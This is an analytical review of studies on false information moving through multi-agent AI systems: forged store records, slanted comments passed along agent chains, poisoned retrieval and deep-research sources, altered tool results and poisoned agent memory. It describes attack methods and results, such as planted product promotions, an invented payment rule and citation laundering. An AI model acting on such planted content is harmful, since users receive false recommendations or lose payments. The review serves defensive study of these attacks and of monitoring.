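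*Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (Bronder, 2026) reports three small studies in which Claude Opus 5 had to look up the colour code of an invented item. The model adopted a false code in 14 of 24 trials when a tool result supplied it, and in none of 22 when an earlier assistant message did. In a repeat four days later, it adopted the false code in 7 of 24 trials with the tool result and none of 24 with the assistant message. Bronder then announced two records in advance and put both in the user's last message. The model adopted the false code in 57 of 60 trials when it was in the tool result and in all 60 when it was in ordinary text.

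Perhaps models rely on text that looks like the material they are supposed to use. A sub-agent's report looks like this because the orchestrator asked for it. Marking the material as doubtful may not change this. In Bronder's first study, 15 of 24 answers were still false when a field in the tool result marked it as unchecked. The field also reduced correct answers from 11 of 12 to 3 of 12 when the record was true. Jiao and colleagues' labels probably worked better because the models had instructions on how to treat each one.

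### When the last agent has no source

Wang and Mannby also simulated a chain of three agents. An attacker misled a worker, which reported its conclusion to an aggregator, the agent that gives the final answer. The aggregator saw neither the attack nor the source. Across five models in this role, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol, aggregators repeated a misled worker's error in 751 of 757 cases. They made no errors in 780 cases when the worker was honest. They also made no errors in 780 cases when they received the source, although the attacker misled the workers as often as before.

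The facts were fictional and the aggregator had only one account of them, so it had no grounds for another answer. The 751 failures are therefore not evidence of poor judgement. Opus 5 did no better than Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much older and cheaper model. Singh and Pawar's reviewer was in the same position when it approved the Boeing report without having the filing.

The perfect result with the source is probably due partly to the task being simple, since a short passage answers each question. Gong and colleagues used harder questions, in which the second agent had to combine several documents or write a database query. They selected 2,667 cases in which it usually answered correctly from its own evidence. After it also read a message from an earlier agent, it got 297 of these wrong (11.1%), and the rate reached 32% for one model on one set of questions. In 77 of 82 such errors that the researchers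 examined, it had copied the earlier agent's specific mistake. Letting the second agent answer before it saw the message did not prevent this. The five models that received the messages included GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, and none was among the strongest available, so better models may resist more often. But an agent that has the source can follow a wrong report when the source takes work to interpret.

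### Is a system only as safe as its weakest agent?

In Wang and Mannby's three-agent chain, the system made no errors once the aggregator had the source, even though the worker was still misled. Their conclusion that the weakest agent determines the safety of the whole system therefore does not hold as a general rule. A weak agent does the most damage when it is the only one that reads the evidence.

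Even then, the system does not always perform as badly as the weaker model. With the archivist's note, the results were close. The system made 20 errors to Haiku 4.5's 22 in Claude Code, and 44 to GPT-5.6-terra's 58 in Codex. With the combined forgery, however, Haiku 4.5 failed on 136 facts when working alone, while the system failed on 75. Either Opus 5 rejected some of the bad reports, or Haiku 4.5 gave both versions of the fact when it only had to summarise.

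The errors also fell on different facts. In Codex, the system failed on 20 of the 58 facts that GPT-5.6-terra got wrong when working alone, and on another 24 that the model got right. Some of this difference is noise, because repeated runs of the same fact disagreed 13% of the time. The weaker model's score when working alone can therefore roughly indicate the system's error rate, but not which answers will be wrong.

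The harm from delegation also depends on the forgery. GPT-5.6-sol accepted the correction notice on 172 of 180 facts when it read the store itself, so a weaker reader could add few errors. Wang and Mannby write that strong orchestrators made only two errors in 1,080 direct runs, but that total covers only the combinations in which the orchestrator did well. Across all the combinations they list in which the forgery had the two signs, orchestrators failed in 331 of 1,980 direct runs (17%). They accept that delegation does harm only in a limited range of cases, where the stronger model would catch the forgery and the weaker one misses it.

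There is also no single ranking of models from weak to strong. In a simulated test of 18 models, Wang and Mannby manipulated the evidence after each model had answered correctly. A forged document led Opus 5 to the false answer in 91% of cases and Haiku 4.5 in only 26%. When another agent asserted the false answer without evidence, Opus 5 never changed its own, while Haiku 4.5 did so in 28% of cases. Across the 18 models, those that resisted one kind of pressure tended to be swayed by the other (rank correlation −0.76). To find the weakest agent, a developer would have to test each model on the kind of input it will receive.

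The reason delegation causes errors is also unsettled. Wang and Mannby suggest that delegation leaves fewer chances to verify a claim. With the combined forgery, Opus 5 used its tools in an average of 6.3 turns when it read the store itself and 3.2 when it delegated. The attack also did not carry over to a code repository, where a quick text search can check a claim. Wang and Mannby call this explanation a hypothesis because delegation changed both what the orchestrator read and how many steps it took.

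The design makes the turn counts harder to interpret. To ensure that Opus 5 delegated, Wang and Mannby used a Claude Code setting that removed its tools for reading files, so it could not have opened the genuine record to check the report. The setting therefore removed both the occasion and the ability to verify, although they describe delegation as removing only the occasion. In normal use, an orchestrator keeps those tools and might check a surprising claim. In Codex, they could only instruct the orchestrator to delegate, and they then confirmed that it had done so in each run.

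### Quoting the record, suspicion and direct reading

Wang and Mannby tried three defences in a working system that, without them, gave the false answer in 15 of 40 runs. Requiring the sub-agent to quote the original record reduced this to 3 of 40. Adding a verifier that was told only that the store might be unreliable reduced it to 1 of 40, and instructing the orchestrator to read the record itself reduced it to 0 of 40. These samples are too small to show which defence is best, and zero errors in 40 runs is compatible with a true error rate as high as 9%.

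Simple suspicion worked surprisingly well, given that warnings helped much less in Gong and colleagues' experiments. Telling agents to prioritize the evidence did not stop them from adopting another agent's wrong answer. A general warning helped less than naming the exact location of the error, which requires knowing where it is. One possible reason is that Wang and Mannby's forgeries contained two clear signs for a suspicious agent to find.

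Suspicion may also do harm that the experiment could not detect. Archives do issue genuine corrections, but every correction in these stores was false, so an agent that rejected all of them would have scored perfectly. Gong and colleagues measured a similar harm, finding that removing an earlier agent's message lowered accuracy by 21 to 25 percentage points when the message was correct.

If the orchestrator reads the records itself, it doesn't have to rely on the sub-agent's judgement, but it loses much of the benefit of delegation. It would take less work if the sub-agent searched the store and the orchestrator opened only the few records on which the answer depends. Wang and Mannby did not test this, though Bronder's results with a reliable checking tool are encouraging. In 144 trials, 96 of which contained a false code, Opus 5 used the tool every time and never adopted a false code.

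That tool always returned the correct answer, but a search of a store that contains a forgery may not. Without the two signs, the correction notice misled Opus 5 on 175 of 180 facts when the model read the files itself, even though the genuine record was still there. Detecting a forgery like that would take evidence from outside the documents, such as a protected log of who added each file and when.

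## Slanted comments passed along three models

Wang and Mannby's final agent repeated almost every error that reached it when it could not see the source. In *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains*, Hsu, Ku and Chen (2026) studied chains in which every agent had the evidence, but only the first also read comments chosen to sway it. By the third agent, less than half of the comments' effect remained.

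### Thirty-two recall cases and ten comments

In 2025 Taiwan held recall votes on whether to remove 31 legislators from the main opposition party and the mayor of Hsinchu before their terms ended. Hsu and colleagues asked agents whether each of the 32 officials should be recalled. An agent answered on a seven-point scale from strong opposition to strong support, which the researchers converted to a range from −1 to +1. It also gave its confidence and a short reason.

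Every agent read the same official evidence, which consisted of about 165,000 Chinese characters of Wikipedia background and 7,108 posts from the officials' own Facebook pages. The first agent also read ten genuine comments from the social network Threads, which the researchers selected from a collection of 82,325 and skewed heavily towards recall. Each later agent received the previous agent's stance, confidence and reason, with no sign that the comments existed. The chains used GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all well behind the models of December 2026. Six arrangements covered every possible order of the three models, and three used a single model throughout.

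The researchers ran matching chains without the comments and measured the difference in stance. They could not count errors because there is no agreed correct answer on whether a politician deserves to lose office. The comparison also removes much of the effect of anything a model already knew about the outcome of the votes. All 24 legislators and the mayor survived the votes of 26 July, as Taipei Times (2025) reported, and the other seven legislators survived theirs on 23 August. Hsu and colleagues chose models whose training data ended before the votes, but the cutoff they list for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is July 2025, the month of the first votes.

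### How much of the shift survived

Without the comments, the first agents leaned slightly against recall (−0.18 on average), possibly because much of the evidence came from the officials' own pages. The comments moved the average by +0.171, about half a step on the seven-point scale, to almost exactly neutral. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved most (+0.28), from mild opposition to mild support. GPT-4.1 moved by +0.17, and Gemini 2.5 Flash by +0.07, which could be chance. A hundred comments had about the same effect as ten, and fifty had less.

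| Comments shown to the first agent only | First agent | Second agent | Third agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slanted towards recall | +0.171 | +0.105 | +0.078 |
| Slanted against recall | −0.066 | −0.058 | −0.047 |

The shift towards recall was 54% smaller at the third agent than at the first, but still statistically significant. The decline slowed from 39% at the first handoff to 26% at the second. No chain had more than three agents, so the experiment can't show whether the remaining shift would eventually disappear.

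Hsu and colleagues write that the opposite slant decays in the same way, but it lost only 29% over the two handoffs. That percentage is rough, because the initial shift of −0.066 was not statistically significant. The researchers also selected the two sets of comments differently.

The average shift at the second and third agents was about +0.12 when every agent could read the comments and about +0.09 when only the first could, a difference of 0.032. Keeping untrusted text away from later agents therefore reduced its influence, but most of that influence still reached them through the first agent's message.

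The order of the models made no detectable difference. The shift also faded in single-model chains, to an average of +0.116 at the later agents, compared with +0.079 in mixed chains. With only 32 cases, that gap could be noise, so it is unclear whether mixing models helps.

### The stance received and the stance the evidence implies

To find out why the shift faded, Hsu and colleagues compared each receiver's answer with the answer the same model gave when it had only the official evidence. They treat a handoff as a weighting between two stances, which can be written as

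s = w × r + (1 − w) × e

where s is the receiver's answer, r the stance it received and e the stance its own evidence implies. The weight w is 1 if the receiver copies the message and 0 if it ignores it. The two stances differed in 366 of the 576 handoffs. In those, receivers moved an average of 24% of the way from r back to e, which makes w about 0.76.

Suppose the first agent passes on a stance of +0.40, and the second agent's evidence implies −0.10. The second agent then answers

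0.76 × 0.40 + 0.24 × (−0.10) = 0.304 − 0.024 = +0.28

A third agent with the same evidence and the same weight would answer +0.19. If all three agents would have answered −0.10 without the comments, then the comments shift the first agent's answer by 0.50, the second's by 0.38 and the third's by 0.29. Each handoff multiplies the shift by w, so about 6% of it would remain after ten handoffs.

The measured shifts only partly match the formula. With a weight of 0.76, +0.171 should fall to +0.130 and then to +0.099, but the actual figures were +0.105 and +0.078. The second handoff fits well, but the first reduced the shift more than the formula predicts. The formula also fails when every agent reads the comments. Both r and e should then carry the full shift, so it should not fade, yet the later agents shifted by only about +0.12. Perhaps the comments have less effect on an agent that also has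 another agent's judgment to consider.

Few individual receivers averaged the two stances. When the message came from a different model, 53% of receivers copied its stance exactly, 22% gave the answer their own evidence implied, and 20% gave an answer in between. When the message came from the same model, 76% copied its stance. The 24% is therefore an average over agents that mostly either adopted the message's stance or returned fully to their own reading.

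Hsu and colleagues write that receivers discount a stance in proportion to its distance from their own reading, but their figures show a weaker relationship. The average correction for gaps of three or more steps was only 1.7 times the correction for gaps of one step. An extreme judgment may therefore keep a larger share of its influence than a moderate one.

### Evidence or a default opinion

Sociologists have long used weighted averages to describe how people influence one another. In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, a person's next opinion combines their initial belief, their current opinion and their neighbours' opinions. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026) report in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* that this model closely matches the behaviour of groups of language-model agents. An agent in a chain has one neighbour and no earlier answer of its own, so the model reduces to the formula above.

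The formula doesn't show why a receiver's answer moves back. The receiver may be responding to the evidence, or the model may have a default stance on recalls that it returns to regardless of what the documents contain. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out a default, because they didn't compare the receivers' answers with each model's average stance across cases.

Two studies of discussions between agents suggest that a model's default opinions can be strong. In *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026) had groups of 30 agents discuss climate change, vaccines and gun control. Their predictions of a group's average opinion had up to 88% less error when they included a pull towards a fixed opinion specific to the model and topic. The agents' starting opinions had almost no weight. In *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects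 in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025) found that pairs of agents usually converged within a round or two. For most of the six models, the strongest influence was a pull towards roughly the opinion the model gave when asked alone. In both studies, however, the researchers assigned the starting opinions and gave the agents no documents to support them. Agents may still hold on to opinions they draw from evidence.

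The difference matters most in a chain whose later agents have no source. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) cites models of human learning in which each learner sees only the previous learner's output. In these models, the output drifts towards what the learners already expect and away from the evidence. An injected opinion could also fade in such a chain without the final answer becoming better supported.

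Fading can also remove useful information. If the ten comments had contained an important fact missing from the official evidence, later agents might have discounted it too.

### Receivers that abandon their own reading

Gong and colleagues found that an agent with its own evidence does not always return to it. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) reports the same weakness in newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents in that study judged whether another agent had completed a task, and could run code, query databases and inspect files to find out. The researchers added a false note saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict. Across four models and five sets of tasks, the note overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that had been correct without it.

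In most of these reversals by the two Claude models (67 to 75%), the model checked the work, reached the right conclusion in its own words and then deferred to the note. Both models reversed more often in runs where they took more steps.

Differences in how the messages presented an earlier judgment may explain part of the contrast with Taiwan. In their prompt, Hsu and colleagues attributed the judgment to "a previous commentator", called it "for reference only" and told the receiver to form its own view from the evidence. Brown and colleagues used a note that claimed confidence and expertise. When they varied the supposed source in a related test, citing a domain expert had the largest effect and citing an earlier language-model judge had the smallest, though still substantial, effect. A developer whose prompt presents the previous agent's output as established work should not expect the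 same fading.

### What crosses the handoff

Hsu and colleagues also varied what each agent passed on and measured how far the second and third agents moved from their evidence-only stance. The average shift was 0.097 with the full message, 0.067 with only the reason, and 0.021 with only the stance and confidence. Most of the influence therefore came from the written reason. But a reason can also state the conclusion, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the argument from that of the stated conclusion.

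In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) compared the same two parts of a message in debates between copies of small open-weight models. The reasoning accounted for 69% of the combined effect in Qwen3.5-9B and 60% in Gemma-4-E4B. The same calculation on the Taiwanese figures gives 76%. A stated conclusion can matter too. When Gong and colleagues changed only the conclusion of a message and left the rest of the reasoning intact, accuracy changed significantly in four of nine combinations of model and test.

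Passing on only a number would thus have blocked much of the influence in Taiwan, but it would also have removed everything a later agent could check. Hsu and colleagues recommend keeping provenance and marking which parts of a message the sources support. They did not test this recommendation, or measure how much accuracy their chains lost or how much time they added. They also did not test an attacker who knows that later agents will reread the evidence and adapts the comments to get past them, so the 54% reduction may not hold against such an attacker.

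### Why the transcripts look clean

A person reading the agents' messages would find little sign of the slanted comments. GPT-4.1, used as a judge, classified only 4.9% of the first agents' reasons as restating a claim from the comments. The stances given with the other 95.1% still shifted by +0.147.

The judge had to quote the matching words from the reason, and it did not count an argument that the agent could have drawn from the official evidence. This strict test would miss cases where the comments led an agent to pick less flattering facts from the Wikipedia background. The researchers also did not check the judge against human readers.

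The paper found that the reasons became more negative in tone in 28 of the 32 cases, and concluded that the comments work through tone rather than argument. The causation could run the other way, since an agent that has become more favourable to removing an official will probably write about that official more negatively.

Hsu and colleagues write that audits of reasoning traces miss the attack, but they examined only the short reason each agent gave with its answer. A reasoning trace, the text a model generates to work through a problem before it answers, can reveal much more. In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) added a misleading sentence to medical questions. The sentence came up in 81 to 98% of traces but in only 7 to 90% of visible answers, depending on the model and the kind of sentence. A monitoring model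 that read an open model's traces, with guidance on what to look for, caught 78% of the corrupted decisions and raised false alarms on 5% of the others. It caught at most 32% from visible answers. Companies with the most capable models generally withhold the full traces, so developers who build chains on those models have to rely on the weaker evidence.

Even a full trace may start too late to show what changed an agent's answer. Batra and colleagues made agents answer right after reading the other agents' messages, before they could write any reasoning. Of the agents that would go on to change their answer, 49 to 65% already gave the new one. In those cases, the later reasoning may have justified a decision the agent had already made from reading the messages.

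How text reaches a model also matters. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) tested 15 open-weight models with hints about a preferred answer. All 15 followed a hint without mentioning it more often when it came in a tool's result than when it came in the user's message. In the Taiwanese experiment, the comments were part of the user's message, but an agent that searches social media would receive them from a tool.

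Hsu and colleagues detected the influence by comparing runs with and without the comments. A developer could do the same for any untrusted source by running the first agent twice. But in a single case, a shift of half a step would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation between runs.

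## False text in web pages and tool results

Hsu and colleagues gave the slanted comments to the first agent themselves. Outside an experiment, false text reaches an agent only when the agent's own search or tool call returns it. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) presents the first targeted attack on retrieval stores, which is built around this requirement. The attacker picks a question and a false answer, then plants text in the store. The attack works if the search returns the planted text for that question and the model then adopts the false answer. The same two steps apply on the open web, where the attacker has much less control over the search.

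### From five planted texts to one

Zou and colleagues planted five texts per question in a database of about 2.7 million texts, and the attack succeeded on 97% of the questions from one standard test set. They tested models such as GPT-4 and LLaMA-2, which are now several generations old.

Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, points out that the system retrieved only five texts per question, so the false ones could fill every place. When they did, the model was in much the same position as Wang and Mannby's aggregator, which had only one account of the facts. According to *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), the attack works only when false texts outnumber correct ones among those retrieved. The 97% therefore mainly measures how well the planted texts dominated the search results.

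Later attacks insert a single false text among genuine ones. Korn tested one such attack on 921 questions for which the search normally returned correct evidence. All the systems ran on GPT-5-mini. An ordinary system, which retrieves ten passages and answers in one step, gave the false answer to 81.9% of the questions it otherwise answered correctly. A system in which the model could search and compare a much larger set of passages on the topic gave the false answer to 24.4% of such questions. Without the false text, both systems answered about 92% of questions correctly. Korn also tried a debate between ten agents that each read one passage, but it produced no answer to 41.4% of questions even without the false text.

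*Poisoned Playbooks* (2026), which tested AI security agents, found that Claude Opus 4.6 rejected some of the false claims that Opus 4 had accepted. Other claims misled both models, and an attack's success depended partly on whether the agent had evidence that could refute the claim. *Confundo* (2026) reports that slight rephrasing can halve the effectiveness of earlier attacks.

Defences can cause errors of their own. *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) compared answers to the same questions with and without each defence. The defences blocked some attacks, but for some other questions the attacker's answer appeared only when a defence was in use. An overall attack success rate does not show these new failures.

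### How a research agent chooses what to read

A research agent, often sold as "deep research", takes a broad question and returns a long report with citations. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides this work into planning, retrieval, evidence integration and report generation. The agent splits the question into smaller ones and writes search queries for each. It sends these to a search engine, reads the short extracts in the results and opens some of the pages. Then it decides which claims to believe, and often searches again because of something it has read. A single question can lead to hundreds of searches. Finally, the agent writes the report and cites a source for each main claim.

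False text can influence both what an agent looks for and what it concludes. In 3,520 simulated runs, Luo and colleagues planted pages that introduced a made-up criterion for comparing the options. The attacker's option became the top pick in 16 to 28% of reports, while prompt injection with the same budget had almost no effect.

Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, found that many queries lead to the same few pages. An outside attacker could therefore place text where an agent will find it without knowing the user's question or the agent's queries. They tested three open research systems, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, all running on the older GPT-4o mini. They used 176 questions on 11 topics, including antivirus software, cryptocurrency, dating apps, restaurants and cancelling subscriptions.

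Between 17 and 23% of the URLs the systems retrieved belonged to platforms for user-generated content, mainly Reddit. In each system, at least 10 of the 11 topics had a user-generated page that was retrieved for two or more questions. OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a comparison of two vacuum cleaners. All three systems used Google's search results, and on a subject like cancelling a particular internet contract, a few long discussions are relevant to almost any query.

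The overlap also reflects how the researchers created the questions. A model produced most of them by rewording one to three originals per topic, so all 11 vacuum-cleaner questions are about which of the same two machines is better. Questions that differ more would probably share fewer pages.

### Thirteen words on one page

For each system and topic, Zhang and colleagues chose the user-generated page that appeared most often in normal runs. Whenever the search returned that page, a program added about 13 words promoting an invented product or business to the page's extract. This did not change the live web. Their reported percentages are consistent with roughly 120 to 160 poisoned runs per system.

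| Share of runs | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search returned the altered page | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
| Report cited the page | 60.6% | 55.2% | 34.4% |
| Report named the invented item | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |
| Report named the item, if the search returned the page | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |

In one run, Co-STORM recommended a Mexican restaurant near Austin that does not exist and cited a Reddit page as the source.

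Zhang and colleagues write in their abstract that 38 to 51% of reports cited the attacker's content. In their results, that range is the share of reports that named the invented item, counting only runs in which the search returned the page. Over all runs, 22 to 37% of reports named it. Between 34 and 61% cited the page, but the page also held genuine content, so a citation doesn't prove that the report used the false text. Luo and colleagues repeat the abstract's mislabelled figure in their survey.

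The share of reports that name the invented item is the rate at which the search returned the page multiplied by the rate at which the agents then named the item. For STORM, this is 0.762 × 0.486 = 37%. Zhang and colleagues call retrieval the bottleneck, which is true of citations in Co-STORM, since it cited the page every time the search returned it. For mentions, the second rate is lower than the first in all three systems, and the agents left out the item in about half or more of the runs in which they had received it.

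When the search returned the altered page, 45 to 100% of reports named an invented roadside assistance service, but only 0 to 30% named an invented cryptocurrency. The researchers suggest that models are less likely to accept claims about unknown currencies.

The researchers also tested longer text by adding about 130 words to the end of complete Reddit threads. This text made up less than 4% of everything the agents retrieved, yet 18 to 31% of all reports named the invented item. Placing the text last probably weakened the attack, but the researchers picked the target pages from the systems' own search logs, which a real attacker would not have.

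After a draft of the paper appeared, moderators of Reddit forums on medical supplements reported that they were already receiving such posts. Zhang and colleagues then ran Co-STORM on 460 questions adapted from real posts about supplements. The search returned altered content in 21.5% of runs, and 10% of reports named a compound that does not exist. The search returned altered content less often than in the main experiment, as expected if that experiment's reworded questions had inflated the overlap.

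The researchers did not attack commercial products, because that would have meant publishing false text on the live web, but they examined which sources those products cite. User-generated pages accounted for 12.1% of citations in Google's Gemini Deep Research but only 0.4% (3 of 748) in OpenAI's Deep Research. This attack could well be much less effective against OpenAI's product, although citations don't show everything an agent reads.

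### Newer models and a single false document

In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested two open research systems using more recent models, including DeepSeek-V4 Pro and Qwen3.5-397B. For each of 100 research tasks, they wrote documents supporting a false conclusion and added them to the material the agent could search. No report reached the false conclusion without these documents. With one document, 54.7% of reports endorsed it, and using five raised this only to 58.3%.

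The models that ran the research systems had themselves judged the documents misleading. Zhu and colleagues kept a document only if five models, including these, all judged it misleading when given web search. An agent can therefore adopt a claim during research that the same model would reject if asked to check it.

The timing of the false document mattered more than its position in the search results. Agents adopted its conclusion in 40.5% of runs when the document was there from the start, and in 85.5% when it arrived just before they wrote the report. Earlier arrival leaves time for other evidence to displace the claim. Agents also adopted the conclusion in 61% of reports when the document resembled a research paper, compared with 37.5% when it resembled a social media post.

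Gemini Deep Research adopted the false conclusion in 27% of runs when given one document and 54% when given three, although it could also search the live web. The researchers had to supply these documents directly, so the result measures only how often the system adopted the conclusion, not how often it would find such documents on its own.

### Blocking pages and detecting false text

The simplest defence is to exclude user-generated pages. Zhang and colleagues blocked eight platforms in Co-STORM, which stops the attack on those platforms but leaves other editable sites open. They conclude that blocking lowers report quality, but the measured loss was small. A grading model gave the reports an average of 4.26 out of 5 with blocking and 4.30 without. The real loss may be larger, since the grader mostly rewards well-organised writing and may not lower the score when first-hand experience is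 missing. Other customers' accounts may be the best evidence available on how to cancel a contract, for example.

Automatic detection did worse, with three tools that look for unnatural text scoring between 0.62 and 0.68 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The planted text was more fluent than genuine posts, so a filter that discards awkward writing would remove the genuine posts first.

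Zhang and colleagues also found that a poisoned report resembled the clean report on the same question more closely than clean reports on different questions resembled one another. They take this as evidence that filtering finished reports does not work. But two reports on the same question should be more alike anyway, so a fairer baseline would be the similarity between two clean reports on the same question. The researchers did not test how accurately a language model could screen each extract. They estimated only that checking user-generated pages alone would require 7 to 11% more model calls.

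Zhu and colleagues tested two defences in one system, an instruction telling the agent to verify its evidence and a second agent that checked the finished report claim by claim. Without a defence, 60 to 76% of reports adopted the false conclusion. The instruction reduced this to 37 to 57%, and the second agent to 20 to 58%, depending on the model. With both, the range was 15 to 62%. The second agent searched the same material as the first, including the false documents, so it could find apparent support for the claim it was checking.

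### What a citation tells the next reader

Luo and colleagues use the term "citation laundering" for when a report cites a poisoned page and so makes its content look verified. Checking the report against its source does not catch the error, because the source contains the same false claim. The surrounding citations may be accurate, which makes the false one look more reliable, and few readers will open every link in a report with dozens. A reader who does may find that a confident recommendation is based only on an anonymous comment. An agent that receives the report as text and does not open the links cannot detect this.

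Zhang and colleagues did not measure this step. Their experiment ended with the report, which they did not give to people or other agents. Luo and colleagues warn that later searches could use published reports as sources, but they did not test this either.

The closest evidence comes from Jiao and colleagues, who tested twelve models on 100 sets of five pages, each set repeating one weakly sourced claim. Seven models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, presented the claim as established in 29 to 96% of cases. The other five, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, did so in at most 5%. In these sets, the original page's wording revealed that the sourcing was weak. When only the citations showed that the pages shared an origin, just three models (GPT-5.5, o3 and Claude Opus) clearly distinguished one source from two independent ones.

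A research report, like a sub-agent's summary, can leave out the original page's wording. Comparing several pages may not help if an attacker controls more than one. In their summary of *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (2026), Luo and colleagues say that ten agents became worse at recognising suspicious evidence when false pages supported one another. When told to verify, the agents checked more but seldom corrected their conclusions.

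### Wrong results from tools that appear to work

Tools that calculate or look up data can also return wrong results without an error message. Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, tested this by asking an agent questions about small tables of sales, stock and similar data. The agent ran code or a database query, and a program altered the result before the agent received it. In one example, the table showed that Store B had the highest revenue, $450,000, but the altered result gave that figure for Store A. The table never changed, so the agent could always have looked up the correct answer.

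The main test had 118 tasks and used GPT-5.4-mini in three agent frameworks, which are software packages that connect a model to its tools. Tao and Yin measured how often the agent succeeded with and without altered results. When an altered result reached the agent, they also recorded two behaviours. Adoption without checking, which they call "blind compliance", means the agent gave the false answer without pointing out a problem or gathering fresh evidence. Recovery means the agent pointed out a problem, gathered fresh evidence, or both, and then answered correctly.

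| Framework | Success with correct results | Success with altered results | Adoption without checking | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| smolagents | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.15 |
| AutoGen | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.32 |

The success rates understate the effect of altered results because they cover all 118 tasks, including the 14 to 26% in which no altered result reached the agent. If agents solved those tasks at their normal rate, they answered correctly in about 62% of the runs where an altered result did reach them with LangGraph and AutoGen, and 45% with smolagents.

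Many of those correct answers came without any recorded check, possibly because an altered result sometimes still contained the right number elsewhere. Tao and Yin tested this separately on 24 tasks with public data, using Claude Haiku 4.5. The model answered 20 correctly when the program altered one of three copies of the number, and none when it altered all three.

### A second attempt and a checklist

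Tao and Yin's proposed remedy, Generic Guard, runs the task twice. The second run receives the first answer as an unverified claim and must check it against the data. Both runs also get a checklist, which includes units, filters, denominators and whether each value belongs to the right name. On the 118 tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5, the success rate with altered results was 0.89 without a remedy and 0.97 with Generic Guard. But simply running the task again and keeping the second answer raised the rate to 1.00 and took slightly less time (36 seconds on average, compared with 40).

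The second attempt did so well because the program altered only the first relevant result, and later queries returned correct data. This is a reasonable model of a temporary fault, but a tool with a permanent bug or a poisoned page would give the agent the same wrong information each time.

To test a persistent error, Tao and Yin reused the 24 public-data tasks and had the model try each one twice more after it had given a false answer. When the repeated query returned correct data, starting again succeeded in all 48 attempts and reviewing the first answer in 47. Both methods failed in all 48 attempts when the query returned the same wrong number.

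In those failed attempts, the program altered only the figure the task asked for, so correct evidence was still available. The model could have checked a false average by requesting the total and the count, or by reading the rows, but it did not successfully run any such query in the 96 attempts.

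## False entries in agents' memory

An agent's memory can keep returning the same wrong information, as the altered query did in Tao and Yin's tests. This can continue even after the email or web page that the information came from is gone.

### How a message becomes a rule

At the start of a task, an agent's memory system searches its entries and adds the results to the context window along with the user's request. The agent then carries out the task, which may involve reading emails, web pages and other text that strangers wrote. When the session ends, the memory system saves information from it, often after a language model has shortened or reworded the text. The next task starts with a fresh context window, so the agent knows about earlier sessions only through its memory. Data therefore passes from one session to the next much as it passes between agents in a chain.

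When an agent writes to its memory, it can record a stranger's claim as the user's own preference. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that falsely suggests the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent that saves the claim as a user preference may forward every later invoice too. Security companies have already reported memory manipulation in real-world use.

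An entry can also become false because the memory system leaves something out. In an example from *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026), an attacker adds a payment instruction to a supplier's document and states that it applies only until 30 June. The agent saves the payment details without the date. On 13 July it treats them as a standing rule and pays an invoice into an obsolete account. Agents seldom catch such errors by rechecking. *AgentCanary* (2026), which tested twelve models, found that many agents appear to treat retrieved memory as trustworthy.

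Models may find it harder to reject planted preferences and rules than false facts. In *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems*, Wang (2026) planted both kinds of content in conversations with Llama 3.1 8B and tested the model ten turns later. It rejected false facts, such as a wrong capital of France, in all ten trials, but followed a planted preference in all ten. Training gives a model no way to check a user's preferences or a supplier's bank details. Training doesn't always protect a model from false facts either. In a longer test, two small Qwen models had adopted a false fact by turn 20 in every trial.

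### From stored poison to a changed action

MemoryDojo has 155 sequences of 3 to 60 tasks in office work, travel, banking and Slack messaging. Yang and colleagues added poisoned text to a single tool result, normally in the first task. The agent then did ordinary tasks. They recorded whether its memory returned the poisoned text and whether the agent did what the attacker wanted, such as transferring $10 or recommending a particular hotel. The main tests used GPT-5.6-Luna, which is older than OpenAI's leading models of December 2026.

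The table shows the results of a basic attack on the 93 sequences that stay within one kind of work.

| Memory system | Sequences in which it stored the poison | Later tasks in which it returned the poison | Share of those in which the agent acted on it | Share of all later tasks affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 23.4% | 21.0% |
| Memora | 97.8% | 86.2% | 23.7% | 20.4% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 23.6% | 15.3% |
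| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 13.9% | 7.9% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 23.2% | 7.8% |

The share of later tasks affected is the retrieval rate multiplied by the rate at which the agent acted on what it retrieved:

A-MEM: 0.8984 × 0.2339 = 21.0%

Graphiti: 0.3343 × 0.2321 = 7.8%

The products match the measured shares, so the agent almost never carried out the attacker's goal in tasks where memory did not return a poisoned entry. This is good evidence that the later effects came through memory.

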